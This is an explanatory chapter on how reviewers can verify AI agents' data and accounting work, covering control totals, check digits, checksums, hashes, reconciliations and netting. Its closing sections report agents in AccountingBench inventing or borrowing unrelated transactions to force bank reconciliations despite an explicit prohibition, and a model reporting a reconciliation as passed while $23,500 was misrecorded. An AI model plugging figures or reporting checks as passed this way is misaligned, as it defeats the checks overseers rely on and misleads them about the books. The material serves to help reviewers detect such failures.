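The agent has to test for repeats separately. After the faulty join, the 1,212 rows contain the same 1,200 distinct invoice numbers as the source, so a comparison that ignores repetition would pass. None of the three tests checks the amounts. To do that, the agent has to match each invoice with its source row and compare the two figures.

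Open Textbooks for Hong Kong calls such a comparison one-for-one checking and advises reserving it for small numbers of valuable transactions because it is expensive. That advice makes sense for a person comparing two printed lists, but a computer can match 1,200 invoices in less than a second, and the reviewer then reads only four numbers, all of which should be zero. When the source has a reliable identifier for each record, there is little reason to rely on totals alone. Totals are still worth showing because the reviewer can compare them with a figure from the sales office without opening the source files.

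If the reviewer has no complete list to compare with, serial numbers can partly replace it. A sequence check sorts the records by number and reports gaps, repeats and numbers outside the expected range. It would find a missing invoice 3150. But if the West file stops after invoice 3280, the numbers from 3001 to 3280 have no gaps, and the check will report the last 20 invoices as missing only if someone has entered 3300 as the batch's final number. The batch control ticket supplied this information by recording the first and last numbers. The method fails when many outside parties issue the numbers, as with customers' own order numbers.

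### When the difference is divisible by nine

When two totals disagree, bookkeepers sometimes divide the difference by nine. If it divides evenly, someone may have swapped two neighboring digits.

Swapping two adjacent digits, a and b, changes their value from 10a + b to 10b + a. The difference is 9(b − a), multiplied by 10, 100 or more if the digits are further to the left. In the invoice for $2,500 that became $5,200, the difference is $2,700, or 9 × 300. The 300 suggests that the digits differ by 3 and are in the thousands and hundreds places, which narrows the search. The wrong customer number above follows the same rule, since 54 is 9 × 6.

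Several other errors produce a difference that is a multiple of nine. Adding a zero to an amount increases it by nine times its original value, so $250 entered as $2,500 is off by $2,250. Recording West's $900,000 as $900 leaves a difference of $899,100, which is 9 × 99,900. One whole number in nine is divisible by nine, so a difference can also be a multiple of nine by chance. The $36,000 of dropped West invoices in the table is a multiple of nine, although no digits changed places.

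If swapped digits cause 10 out of every 100 differences, about 10 of the other 90 will also be divisible by nine by chance. A difference divisible by nine then has about a 50% chance of coming from a swap. That justifies looking for a swap first, but not changing a figure until the source confirms it. A difference that isn't divisible by nine can't come from a single swap alone, though a swap may have occurred along with another error.

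The hint is probably less useful for work by agents than for work by people, because a script that copies amounts from one file to another doesn't swap digits. A person who typed the source data might have swapped them, but that error would already be there when the agent took its first total, so no difference would appear. A model that read the amounts from a scanned page might also have swapped digits.

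### The missing COVID-19 cases in England

In October 2020, England's health authorities discovered that they had lost track of 15,841 positive COVID-19 tests over eight days, according to *Coronavirus update on testing and treatments*, Hancock's statement to Parliament as Health Secretary. He blamed a failure in the automated transfer of files from the laboratories to Public Health England, the agency that compiled the figures. The people tested had received their results, but their cases were missing from both the daily statistics and the contact-tracing system.

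Accounts differ about what the process cut off. According to BBC News' *Excel*, the laboratories sent their results as plain text files, and Public Health England loaded them into Excel templates in an old format that holds about 65,000 rows. Each case took several rows, so a template held only about 1,400 cases, and the process left off the rest. ICAEW's *Excel Tip of the Week 366* gives the exact limit, 65,536 rows, and explains that Excel lost the surplus rows when it opened the text file. *Does Contact Tracing Work?* (Fetzer and Graeber, 2020) also describes a table cut short at the row limit.

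Baroness Harding, the head of the contact-tracing service, denied in a letter of October 12, 2020 that the old format was the cause. She wrote in the letter, which UK Parliament published, that some Excel files had exceeded a size threshold and so had not been uploaded. *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event* (Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues, 2023) likewise describes data files that failed to import from one system into another.

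On either account, a record count would have exposed the loss. The central system should have contained as many positive cases as the laboratories' files. The BBC's figures show 50,786 cases reported and 15,841 missing over the eight days, so the reference figure would have been 66,627. The system was short by 24%, or an average of 1,980 cases a day, which is more than any sensible tolerance would have allowed.

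But it would have mattered where the count was taken. If Excel cut off the rows, a count from the Excel template would have matched the central system because both lacked the same cases, so the reference figure had to come from the laboratory's original text file. If whole files were not uploaded, the row count for each uploaded file would still have matched. Someone would have had to compare the number of files sent with the number received, or compare the total number of cases across all files. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong recommends batch logs for this purpose, since a total for one batch can't show that another never arrived.

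According to Harding's letter, the service already had automated and manual checks, and the immediate fix was to split large files into smaller ones. Splitting them avoids the size limit but creates more files to account for, so a count of files becomes more important.

Findlater and colleagues later compared the affected cases with others from the same days. Contact tracing finished about three days later for the affected cases than for the others. They found signs of more infections outside the household, but no significant difference in contacts' hospital admissions or deaths.

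A reviewer can also quickly check whether a table in an agent's deliverable ends exactly at a known software limit, such as row 65,536 in the old Excel format. If it does, the table has probably been cut short.

### Tests in data pipelines

Companies now run similar checks in data pipelines, which are series of programs that collect and transform data on a schedule. Deequ, a software library from Amazon, lets engineers write what its developers call unit tests for data. *Auto-Validate by-History* (Tu, He and colleagues, 2023) gives an example for a table of product reviews that requires each review number to be unique, the marketplace column to contain only listed countries, with no blanks, and the year not to be negative. The tool dbt, which builds database tables from queries, includes tests for unique values, blanks and permitted values, and for whether each identifier in one table exists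 in another. Great Expectations runs similar checks and produces a readable report of the results, much like a control sheet.

In the join example, a test for unique invoice numbers would fail on the 1,212 rows, but a test for identical rows would pass because the two copies of each duplicated invoice carry different addresses from the customer table. *Evaluating Data Quality Tools* (Rehberger, Hütter and colleagues, 2026) compared the documentation of six products and found that the three open-source ones, including Deequ and Great Expectations, look only for exact duplicates. The three commercial products can also find near-duplicates, such as two records for the same person, one with a misspelled surname. None of the six passes the data itself to a language model to find errors of meaning that simple rules miss.

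These tests often lack a figure from the sender, which gave batch control its strength. If an import loses 20 of the 1,200 invoices, each of the remaining 1,180 can still be unique, complete and within range. The tools can count rows, but someone has to supply the expected number.

Tu and colleagues measured how well such tools detect bad data without rules written for each table. They took 2,000 columns from Microsoft's production pipelines and followed each through 60 runs. They counted false alarms by giving every tool the real next batch, 60,000 times in all, and misses by replacing that batch with a similar column from elsewhere, 40,000 times. Deequ and a comparable Google tool were both tested at their recommended settings. Most of their alarms were justified (high precision), but they missed many of the bad batches (low recall). The researchers attributed this to fixed settings that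 don't adapt to each pipeline.

Some replacement columns were too similar to the originals for any tool to tell them apart, so even a perfect method would have scored below 100%. The results also don't show how Deequ performs when an engineer who knows the data writes the rules. They suggest that an agent shouldn't report that data passed validation when it relied on a tool's default settings.

Tu and colleagues' own method sets the limits from earlier runs. If a figure such as the row count has averaged μ with a standard deviation of σ, the tool accepts values from μ − β to μ + β. The chance of a false alarm on sound data is then at most (σ/β)², provided that the figure keeps behaving as it did before. If a pipeline has always produced exactly 50 rows, one for each US state, any other number is suspicious, but a count that usually varies needs a wide range. For example, if the company's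 quarterly invoice count has averaged 1,200 with a standard deviation of 20, β has to be 100 to keep the false-alarm bound at 4%, and the test accepts anything from 1,100 to 1,300 invoices. A workbook without the last 20 West invoices would pass, whereas a comparison with the sales office's own count would show that 20 are missing.

The same weakness appears in smaller errors. Of the faults the researchers planted in numerical columns, randomly changed or deleted digits were the hardest to detect, because they may barely affect the column's distribution. A control total from the source would catch any single error of this kind. Limits based on history are most useful for problems a source total cannot reveal, such as a source that is half its usual size.

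### Errors that pass every count and total

These checks miss offsetting errors, and they also miss records in the wrong category unless they include a separate figure for that category. If an agent labels 40 equipment sales as service sales, the workbook still has the right invoices, amounts, regions and invoice numbers. To catch the error, the reviewer would need an equipment total from outside the workbook or a line-by-line comparison that includes the label.

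The checks also pass if records were already missing before the first count, for instance when the West office exports only 280 of its 300 invoices. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong therefore advises taking batch totals close to when someone creates or receives the documents. In this example, the first count should come from the office's billing system, not the exported file.

These checks also miss an error when the agent applies the same wrong filter to the source and the output. Suppose it takes "sales" to mean paid invoices and leaves out 90 unpaid ones. If it filters the source this way before counting, the check compares 1,110 with 1,110, and the dollar totals, regional totals and full sets of invoice numbers also match.

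The agent can make the filter visible by counting the records before filtering and then accounting for every one it removes. The federal guidance requires the figures for all transactions entered to match the combined figures for those accepted and rejected. The entry on *batch control* adds that totals can confirm that staff have resubmitted the rejected records before releasing the batch. For the sales workbook, the line would read 1,200 received = 1,110 kept + 90 unpaid and removed. The check passes, but a manager who wanted all sales for the quarter can see from the word "unpaid" that the workbook is wrong.

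## Check digits, checksums and file hashes

An agent needs a list of the correct invoice numbers to match its own against the source. Some identifiers, such as payment card numbers, contain an extra digit that lets software reject many wrong numbers without such a list. Checksums and file hashes apply a similar idea to messages and whole files.

| Device | What it covers | Chance that a random change passes | Protects against deliberate substitution |
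|---|---|---|---|
| Check digit | One identifier | 1 in 10 | No |
| 32-bit checksum | A message or file | About 1 in 4.3 billion | No |
| SHA-256, a common cryptographic hash | A file | About 1 in 10^77 | Yes, if the substituter can't change the reference hash |

A hash total has nothing to do with a cryptographic hash despite the name.

### The Luhn algorithm

Hans Peter Luhn, a scientist at IBM, devised the best-known check digit in the 1950s. Payment cards use it, and so do CUSIP numbers, which identify North American securities. To add a check digit to customer number 4417:

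1. Starting with the last digit and moving left, double every second digit. The 7 becomes 14 and the second 4 becomes 8.
2. Subtract 9 from any result above 9, so 14 becomes 5.
3. Add everything up: 4 + 8 + 1 + 5 = 18.
4. Append the digit that brings the sum to a multiple of ten. Here that is 2, and the full number is 44172.

To test 44172, software repeats the calculation, includes the final 2 and gets 20. If an agent swaps the 1 and the 7, the sum for 44712 is 23, and the test fails.

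The algorithm catches every error in a single digit. The doubling and subtraction step turns the digits 0 to 9 into 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. These are all different, so a wrong digit always changes the sum by 1 to 9, and the new sum can't be a multiple of ten.

Swapped neighboring digits are slightly harder to catch. Doubling changes the digits 0 to 4 by 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the digits 5 to 9 by −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0. When two neighbors change places, the doubling moves from one to the other, so the sum changes by the difference between their two amounts. Only 0 and 9 have the same amount, so the check misses a swap between them. For example, 40915 and 49015 both add up to 20 and pass.

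The test also misses a swap of two digits on either side of a third, because the algorithm treats both positions alike. For example, 47142 passes in place of 44172. Leading zeros don't affect the sum, so the test can't show that a spreadsheet has turned account 0044172 into 44172. It does catch the error caused by Excel's 15-digit limit, which turns the last digit of a 16-digit card number into zero. Because only one digit changes, the test fails for every card number that didn't already end in zero.

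### How people get digits wrong

Verhoeff (1969) designed check digits around the mistakes people make. His main data came from the daily work of a payment clearing house and included 12,112 cases of someone replacing one six-digit number with another. The last column below shows how often the Luhn algorithm misses each kind of error, assuming all digits are equally likely.

| Error | Example | Cases | Share | Missed by Luhn |
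|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong digit | 4 becomes 9 | 9,574 | 79.0% | None |
| Neighbors swapped | 12 becomes 21 | 1,237 | 10.2% | 1 in 45 |
| Digits swapped around a third | 132 becomes 231 | 99 | 0.8% | All |
| Both digits of a pair changed alike | 22 becomes 55 | 67 | 0.6% | 1 in 15 |
| Numbers that sound alike | 30 becomes 13 | 59 | 0.5% | 1 in 8 |
| Other | | 1,076 | 8.9% | About 1 in 10 |

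Verhoeff tested many check-digit schemes on these errors. A scheme that makes the digits add up to a multiple of ten missed 1,470 of them, mostly swaps. What he calls the IBM code, which uses the same doubling rule as Luhn's, missed 219, or 1.8%. Verhoeff had already built a scheme with a single decimal check digit that caught every wrong digit and every swap of neighbors, which several writers believed they had proved impossible. His best version missed only 106 errors.

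These 12,112 cases exclude numbers with a missing digit, which accounted for 2,343 of the 22,733 errors in the full collection. A length check would catch those errors if all valid numbers have the same length.

The frequencies describe people writing and typing, so they may not hold for a model that reads numbers from a scanned page.

A check digit can't detect an error when someone copies the wrong number correctly. Verhoeff calls such errors immune. If an agent looks up the wrong customer and enters that customer's number accurately, the check digit is still valid. Verhoeff imagines a system with 100 errors a day, 50 of them immune. One check digit reduces the undetected errors to 55 (the 50 immune ones and a tenth of the rest), and adding a second reduces them only to 50.5.

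### Invented identifiers

For any set of leading digits, exactly one of the ten possible final digits is valid, so a number invented at random has a 1 in 10 chance of passing.

If an agent invents 20 account numbers, about two will pass the check-digit test and 18 will fail. The reviewer will almost certainly notice a problem with the column, but can't assume that the numbers that passed are real. A single invented number has a 10% chance of passing. If the agent's code calculates the check digits for the numbers it makes up, all of them will pass.

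Language models often get these digits wrong when they write identifiers from memory. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on matching medical phrases to codes from SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of clinical terms. When the models couldn't look the codes up, between 18% and 54% of their codes were invalid, overwhelmingly because of wrong check digits. Among the codes the study classes as hallucinated, the check digit was wrong more than 99% of the time in most settings. A genuine code for the wrong disease still passes the check, so the 99% figure doesn't apply to all wrong codes.

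Retired codes also pass a check-digit test. They made up 4.3% to 4.6% of GPT-5.2's codes without lookup and 0.57% with it. Looking up each code in the catalogue is a stronger test because it catches both retired codes and invented ones that happen to have a valid check digit. Verhoeff expected lookup to replace check-digit formulas where computer memory became cheap enough. Check digits are still useful for identifiers such as bank account numbers, because a reviewer usually has no complete list of them.

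### Checksums and cyclic redundancy checks

A checksum protects data in transit or in storage. *Large-Block Modular Addition Checksum Algorithms* (2023) describes the usual procedure. The sender's software calculates a short value from the data and stores it with the data. The receiver's software recalculates the value from the data it receives and compares the two values. If they match, either the data is unchanged or it changed in a way the algorithm can't detect.

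A cyclic redundancy check, or CRC, is a checksum based on division. As mbedded.ninja's *CRCs (Cyclic Redundancy Checks)* (2016) explains, software treats the data as one huge number, divides it by a fixed number and keeps the remainder. In ordinary arithmetic, 2,500 divided by 97 leaves a remainder of 75, and 5,200 leaves 59, so comparing remainders reveals the change to the invoice in the earlier example. But the check would miss a change from 2,500 to 2,597, or to any other number that differs from 2,500 by a multiple of 97, because the remainder would still be 75. Real CRCs use a special form of division on binary digits (bits) and usually a much larger divisor.

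A checksum of k bits has 2^k possible values. If corruption scrambles the data so that every value is equally likely, the chance of matching the original checksum is 1/2^k. That is 1 in 65,536 for 16 bits and about 1 in 4.3 billion for 32 bits.

A good checksum algorithm catches small errors more reliably than random ones. *An Improved Modular Addition Checksum Algorithm* (2023) compares checksums with an ideal k-bit checksum that catches every change of one, two or three bits and misses 1/2^k of all others. The 16-bit checksum it proposes catches every one-bit and two-bit change in data of up to almost 4 kilobytes. It does far better than a 16-bit checksum that simply adds up blocks of data. Like a control total, a simple sum stays the same when two blocks change places.

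### Damaged packets that passed

The 1/2^k estimate covers only damage between the two calculations. Computers send data over the internet in small units called packets. A CRC protects each packet on a single link, such as one between two network devices. A second, weaker checksum, the 16-bit TCP checksum, stays with the packet from the sending computer to the receiving one.

*When the CRC and TCP Checksum Disagree* (Stone and Partridge, 2000) reported on packets that passed the CRC but failed the TCP checksum. According to the abstract in the conference program, this happened to 1 packet in 30,000, on links where the CRC should have missed only 1 error in 4 billion.

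Damage on the links can't explain that rate. By chance, the CRC misses about one damaged packet in 4 billion. To produce one miss for every 30,000 packets received, the links would have to damage more than 130,000 packets for each one that arrived. The damage must have happened where the CRC offered no protection, such as inside a device or the sending computer. Stone and Partridge analyzed 100,000 failed packets and found nearly 100 different error patterns.

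Some damaged packets probably pass the TCP checksum as well. If it misses 1 in 65,536 of the damaged packets that reach it, about one packet in 2 billion arrives with an undetected error. This figure is rough because the 1 in 65,536 rate assumes random errors, and some errors follow patterns.

*How both TCP and Ethernet checksums fail* (2015) describes a likely case of this failure at Twitter. A faulty network switch was damaging packets. The network discarded most of them, but some got through, and corrupt data ended up in a cache. The errors continued after engineers replaced the switch and stopped only when they cleared the cache. Switches recalculate the CRC before forwarding a packet, so a packet damaged inside a switch leaves with a CRC that matches the damaged data. A later update adds that an operating system bug also contributed.

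The checksums in an agent's Excel workbook don't detect data lost before the file was saved. A file in the current Excel format is a zip archive with a 32-bit CRC for each of its parts, which the software calculates when it saves the file. If the import lost 20 West invoices an hour earlier, every CRC is still correct for the workbook without them.

### Cryptographic hashes

Checksums do not protect against someone who changes data on purpose. In the division-by-97 example, a cheat who wants to raise a $2,500 invoice can add any multiple of 97 and keep the remainder of 75. Forging a real CRC takes more calculation but is still easy.

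A cryptographic hash function makes that kind of adjustment impractical. SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit value, usually written as 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same value. Older functions are less secure. Researchers can produce two different files with the same MD5 hash, so MD5 is no longer suitable when someone may have a motive to cheat.

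The protection depends on where the reference hash comes from. If the South office puts its sales file and the file's hash in a shared folder, anyone who can replace the file can also replace the hash. The office should send the hash to the reviewer separately or publish it on a page that only the office can edit.

Reviewers often compare only the first few characters of a hash. Eight characters represent 32 bits, which is enough to detect an accidental mix-up. But a forger could keep making harmless changes to a false file, such as adding spaces at the end, until the first eight characters of its hash matched. That would take about 4.3 billion attempts on average, which an ordinary computer can make in less than a day. Where fraud is possible, software should compare all 64 characters.

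### Hashes of an agent's input files

Hashes can show which version of each file went into a deliverable. Suppose each sales office sends the reviewer the hash of its final file, and the agent's script calculates the hash of every file it reads. The table shows the first four characters of each hash.

| Office | Hash from the office | Hash of the file the agent read |
|---|---|---|
| North | 9c41 | 9c41 |
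| South | b07c | 3fa1 |
| West | 5e28 | 5e28 |

The agent has used a different South file, perhaps the provisional one. The hash exposes this mistake, whereas a control total taken from that same file would not have. The hash doesn't show how large the discrepancy is, so the reviewer still needs the final file's total to work that out.

Opening a workbook and saving it again can change its bytes, and therefore its hash, even if every figure stays the same, so a mismatch doesn't always mean the data is wrong. To avoid these false alarms, the agent should calculate the hash as soon as it receives a file, before opening it in a program that might save changes.

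A matching hash does not prove that the agent used the file. The agent could have calculated the hash of South's final file and then loaded the provisional one, or copied the office's hash into the table. The reviewer can rule out a copied or invented hash by running the hash function on the saved input files, and can then compare the control total of those files with the workbook. If the file with the correct hash adds up to $1,500,000 and the workbook shows $1,460,000 for South, the agent used something else or lost data.

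The reviewer can also use a hash to confirm that the delivered workbook is the one the agent tested. The agent must record this hash outside the workbook, for instance in its final message, because adding it to the file would change the file's hash. Comparing the hashes will detect any change made after the agent calculated the original, but not errors already in the workbook.

All of these hashes can match even when the deliverable is badly wrong. An incomplete export from the West office has a correct hash, and an agent that reads the right files can still use the wrong date to decide which sales belong in the quarter.

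## Balancing and reconciliation

A matching hash shows that a file is the same as an earlier copy, but not that its contents agree with any other record. A reconciliation tests that agreement, whereas a balancing check tests whether a single record is internally consistent. An agent can balance a set of books without outside information, so the check is easy to run but weak.

### Double entry and the trial balance

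Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction at least twice, as a debit in one account and a credit of the same amount in another. Debits increase assets and expenses, while credits increase debts, income and the owners' stake. An entry on the opposite side reduces the account's balance.

A new company might make three entries in its first month:

1. It sells goods for $2,500 on credit. The bookkeeper debits receivables, the account for money that customers owe, and credits sales.
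2. The customer pays $1,000 of the bill. The bookkeeper debits cash and credits receivables.
3. The company pays $600 in rent. The bookkeeper debits rent and credits cash.

A trial balance lists the resulting balance of each account and adds up the two sides:

| Account | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $400 | |
| Receivables | $1,500 | |
| Rent | $600 | |
| Sales | | $2,500 |
| Total | $2,500 | $2,500 |

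The totals must match because every entry puts the same amount on both sides. If the bookkeeper debits rent with $600 but credits cash with only $60, cash shows $940 instead of $400. The debits then come to $3,040, which is $540 more than the credits, so the check fails.

Luca Pacioli's mathematics textbook of 1494 described a test similar to the trial balance, which checks that total debits equal total credits. A clerk who copied each side by hand could easily make an error in only one of them. Accounting software now normally rejects an entry whose two sides differ, and a script normally takes both sides from the same number, so an agent's trial balance catches few errors.

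The line under a balance sheet, which subtracts liabilities and equity from assets, is the same test in another form. The new company has assets of $1,900 (cash of $400 and receivables of $1,500) and no debts. Its equity is its profit, which is also $1,900 (sales of $2,500 minus rent of $600). Both figures come from the same three entries, so their agreement isn't evidence that the entries are right.

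### Errors that leave the books in balance

Each of the following errors changes the new company's accounts, and the trial balance still passes.

| Error | Example | Total of each column | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted transaction | The agent never enters the rent | $2,500 | Cash and profit are $600 too high |
| Wrong account | The agent enters the rent as equipment | $2,500 | Assets and profit are $600 too high |
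| Wrong amount on both sides | The agent enters the sale as $5,200 | $5,200 | Receivables and sales are $2,700 too high |
| Reversed entry | For the customer's payment, the agent debits receivables and credits cash | $4,100 | Cash is $2,000 too low and receivables are $2,000 too high |
| Offsetting errors | The agent adds $100 too much to rent and $100 too much to sales | $2,600 | Rent and sales are $100 too high |

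Offsetting errors pass the test only if their amounts happen to match. The others pass because the test accepts any entry with equal debits and credits, even one for a sale that never happened.

Comparing the agent's entries with the bank statement would expose some of these errors. The statement shows the $600 rent payment that the agent left out and the customer's $1,000 coming in, not going out. But it can't reveal that the agent entered the rent as equipment, because the payment was $600 either way. It also can't reveal the wrong amount for the sale, since the customer has paid only $1,000 so far. To find that error, the agent would have to compare receivables with the invoices or the customer's own records.

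### A bank reconciliation

An older company's cash book shows a balance of $84,300 on March 31, and the bank statement for the same day shows $82,645. The difference, cash book minus bank, is +$1,655. A simple check that expected the two figures to match would fail, even though much of the difference is normal. A reconciliation explains it item by item:

| Item | Effect on the difference | Evidence |
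|---|---|---|
| Deposit made on March 31 that the bank recorded on April 1 | +$6,200 | April statement |
| Payment sent on March 30 that the bank processed on April 2 | −$4,800 | April statement |
| Supplier payment of $1,530 that the company entered as $1,350 | +$180 | Invoice and March statement |
| Unexplained | +$75 | None |
| Total | +$1,655 | |

The deposit and the payment are timing items, meaning that both records are correct but one organization recorded the transaction a few days before the other. Timing items need no correction and should disappear by themselves. If the $6,200 deposit still hasn't reached the bank in May, it wasn't a timing item, and someone has to find out where the money went.

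The supplier payment is a true error, so the company has to correct its cash book to $84,120. Adjusting the bank's figure for the timing items gives $82,645 + $6,200 − $4,800 = $84,045. The remaining difference is the unexplained $75.

A small remainder can come from large errors that nearly cancel out. A $75 difference may be a bank fee that nobody recorded, but it may also be a $9,075 receipt in the cash book that never reached the bank, combined with a $9,000 payment that someone entered twice. To rule out the second case, the agent has to match the two records line by line and list every line that appears in only one of them. If the only unmatched line is a $75 withdrawal without a description, the reviewer knows which transaction accounts for the difference, even if its cause is still unknown.

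Line-by-line matching also needs a starting point at which the two records agreed. If they already differed at the end of February and nobody explained why, matching every line in March will leave the old difference in place.

### Roll-forwards

A roll-forward links the balance at the start of a period to the balance at the end:

opening balance + additions − disposals = closing balance

A company that starts the year with $120,000 of equipment at cost, buys $30,000 more and disposes of $12,000 should end the year with $138,000. If a formula in the workbook calculates the closing balance from the other three figures, the four will always agree, even if some of the inputs are wrong. Comparing them is a useful check when the closing figure comes from a separate source, such as a list that staff made by walking through the building.

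If their list comes to $131,000, the calculated balance is $7,000 higher. The agent finds that a $5,000 machine was still on its way from the supplier at year-end, which is a timing item. It also finds that staff threw away a $1,600 computer without recording the disposal, which is an error in the books. The other $400 remains unexplained.

The opening balance needs its own check against last year's closing balance. Otherwise, an agent that couldn't make the formula work could change the opening figure to $113,000 and match the list exactly.

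The same relation applies to stock, loans, customer balances and many other quantities that carry over from one period to the next. On a bank statement, the closing balance must equal the opening balance plus deposits minus withdrawals. An agent that reads statements from scanned pages can use this to catch a line it missed or misread before it compares the statement with anything else.

### How netting hides errors

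Netting means adding positive and negative differences together, so that they partly or completely cancel. A company might compare what three customers owe according to its own ledger with what the customers' records show:

| Customer | Company's ledger | Customer's records | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $112,500 | $65,000 | +$47,500 |
| B | $18,000 | $65,500 | −$47,500 |
| C | $40,500 | $40,000 | +$500 |
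| Total | $171,000 | $170,500 | +$500 |

The total is off by only 0.3%, and a check with a tolerance of $1,000 would pass. But the company has credited A's payment of $47,500 to B. It will ask A for money that A has already paid, and it won't collect what B owes.

The reviewer needs the sum of the differences without their signs as well as the net difference. Here that sum is $47,500 + $47,500 + $500 = $95,500. For any list of differences d₁, d₂ and so on,

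|d₁ + d₂ + …| ≤ |d₁| + |d₂| + …

and a wide gap between the two sides means that large differences are cancelling. An agent can calculate both figures in a moment, and showing only the net figure saves one cell.

The sum without signs can hide errors too if the agent calculates it from figures that are already net. In the bank reconciliation, a single line for "timing items, +$1,400" would hide the $6,200 deposit and the $4,800 payment. Netting across time also hides errors. If an agent records a $40,000 April sale in March, first-quarter sales are $40,000 too high and second-quarter sales are $40,000 too low, but the half-year total is right.

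### The Post Office Horizon system

A difference between two records doesn't show which one is wrong. In the bank reconciliation, the company corrected its own figure for the supplier payment because the invoice agreed with the bank. If the invoice had been for $1,350, the cash book would have been right, and the company would have had to reclaim $180. The difference is +$180 in both cases, so the company needs a third record, the invoice, to tell which figure is wrong.

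For years, Britain's Post Office treated the records in its Horizon accounting system as correct, with terrible consequences for subpostmasters, the people who ran local branches. Horizon recorded their transactions and calculated how much cash each branch should have. When branches had less, the Post Office held their subpostmasters responsible for the shortfalls and prosecuted some of them.

A branch's cash count alone could not show whether a person or the system was at fault. Suppose Horizon's figure is £24,000 and the staff count £22,750. Someone may have taken £1,250, or the staff may have paid out too much by mistake. But if the system recorded one customer's £1,250 deposit twice, its figure is too high and no money is missing. Recounting the cash would give £22,750 again. The customer's bank statement would reveal the error because it would show only one deposit.

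The public inquiry into the scandal concluded that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that Legacy Horizon, the version branches used until 2010, could make errors (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry Report vol 1*). The inquiry found that, when prosecuting subpostmasters, the Post Office nevertheless maintained the fiction that the system's data was always accurate (reported in Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*).

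The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's subjects include how the Post Office treated people after it identified shortfalls. In *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*, the inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, attributed the harm that so many people suffered to "misplaced reliance" on the Horizon system. According to the inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025), the volume describes this suffering through 17 first-hand accounts.

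An agent that finds a difference between a ledger and a bank statement should report both figures and the evidence for each. It shouldn't attribute the difference to somebody's mistake or theft until a third record supports that.

### Records that agree and are both wrong

Two records can also agree because the same mistake affects both. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case from a set of accounting tasks that Mercor, a company that evaluates AI models, built with the finance software company Ramp. In the task, a fictional law firm sometimes pays costs for its clients and expects to recover them. The firm should record these payments as assets, but it had recorded $23,500 in fees for outside lawyers as ordinary expenses.

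Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, compared the firm's list of recoverable costs with the corresponding account in the general ledger. Both showed $0.00. The model reported that they reconciled and that three other comparisons had passed. Its only recommendation was to relabel three small items worth $2,950. It had retrieved the lawyers' bills but hadn't opened the document that authorized the firm to recover the fees.

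The zeros matched because the missing $23,500 was in neither record. The list and the account were separate files, but both reflected the same decision to treat the fees as an expense. A reconciliation is therefore an independent check only for errors that could have entered one record without entering the other. A bank statement is usually a good reference for the amount and date of a payment because the bank records those itself, but it does not record whether the payment was an expense or an asset.

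This kind of work is still difficult for newer models. Benchek and colleagues tested nine models from 2026 on 160 tasks, 61 of which were reconciliations, where the model had to compare sources and explain or correct the differences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 59.4% of the grading criteria on the reconciliations, and the weakest met 28.5%. No model got more than 2.6% of the 160 tasks fully right in all eight attempts. The researchers chose the hardest tasks from a larger pool, so the scores don't show how often agents fail at everyday bookkeeping.

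In 74 low-scoring attempts by the three best models, most failures came from reasoning and none from using the software tools. The models often found the right documents and calculated correct intermediate figures but later applied the wrong basis or source. In one attempt, Claude Fable 5 released a restricted $15,000 donation because it treated a program director's report as the donor's written permission. The resulting entry could still balance, so a balancing check might not catch the error.

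### What a plug does

In the bank reconciliation, an agent could remove the remaining difference by entering "bank charges, $75". The corrected cash book balance would fall from $84,120 to $84,045 and match the adjusted bank figure. The entry would have equal debits and credits, so the trial balance would pass too.

This is a proper correction if the bank charged $75 and the statement shows it, but without that evidence it is a plug. If the real cause was the $9,075 receipt that never arrived and the $9,000 payment entered twice, both errors are still in the books, with no remaining difference to reveal them. April also starts from a balance that appears to agree, so whoever reconciles it has no reason to look at March.

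Plugs existed long before AI. Bookkeepers who can't explain a difference sometimes put it in a suspense account, a temporary account for items that need investigation. This also makes the columns agree, but readers can see from the account's name that the difference is unexplained. Labeling the $75 "unexplained difference, March" does little harm, but labeling it "bank charges" does much more.

A plug is easy to spot when its amount equals an earlier difference to the cent, no document supports it, and the entry appears after the first failed comparison. An agent can make a plug much harder to recognize without intending to deceive, for example by splitting $75 into adjustments of $41.20 and $33.80 or by choosing real transactions that happen to fill the gap.

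### AccountingBench

In AccountingBench, a test that the software vendor Penrose published in 2025, agents filled gaps with unrelated transactions. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), Penrose used a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. Models had to close the books each month, and Penrose compared their balances with those of a certified public accountant.

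Members of the team explained the design in an online discussion, which the site frontpage reproduces. They gave the models the company's list of accounts, eight months of earlier transactions and tools for running code and database queries. The models started each month with a fresh context but kept the balances and notes from earlier months. To test the bank accounts, the team compared each ledger balance with the closing balance on the statement. The model had to identify the transactions that added up to the difference.

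In Penrose's experiments, the strongest models were typically within 1% of the accountant's balances after the first month. By the later months, overall balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Penrose ran each experiment three times and charted the run with the highest final accuracy, so a typical run was probably less accurate.

The models often passed the bank checks while their books were getting worse. Penrose found that they invented transactions or brought in unrelated ones to make the numbers add up. One agent, struggling with plus and minus signs, wrote, "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference". The instructions explicitly prohibited this. A team member said the prohibition made it less frequent at first, but that the models eventually ignored it.

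An agent searching for transactions that explain a difference will often find a set that matches it to the cent but is unrelated to it. Thirty transactions can form 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, combinations. If each transaction is worth less than $5,000, every combination adds up to less than $150,000, a range that contains only 15 million amounts in dollars and cents. On average, more than 70 combinations share each possible total, though very small and very large totals have fewer.

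False explanations also made later months harder to reconcile. Each month began with the previous month's closing balances, so an early error carried into every later roll-forward. Team members described a bank account whose opening ledger balance differed from the statement by more than $100,000. In such cases, the models tended either to do nothing or to attempt one correction without removing duplicate transactions, which created more errors.

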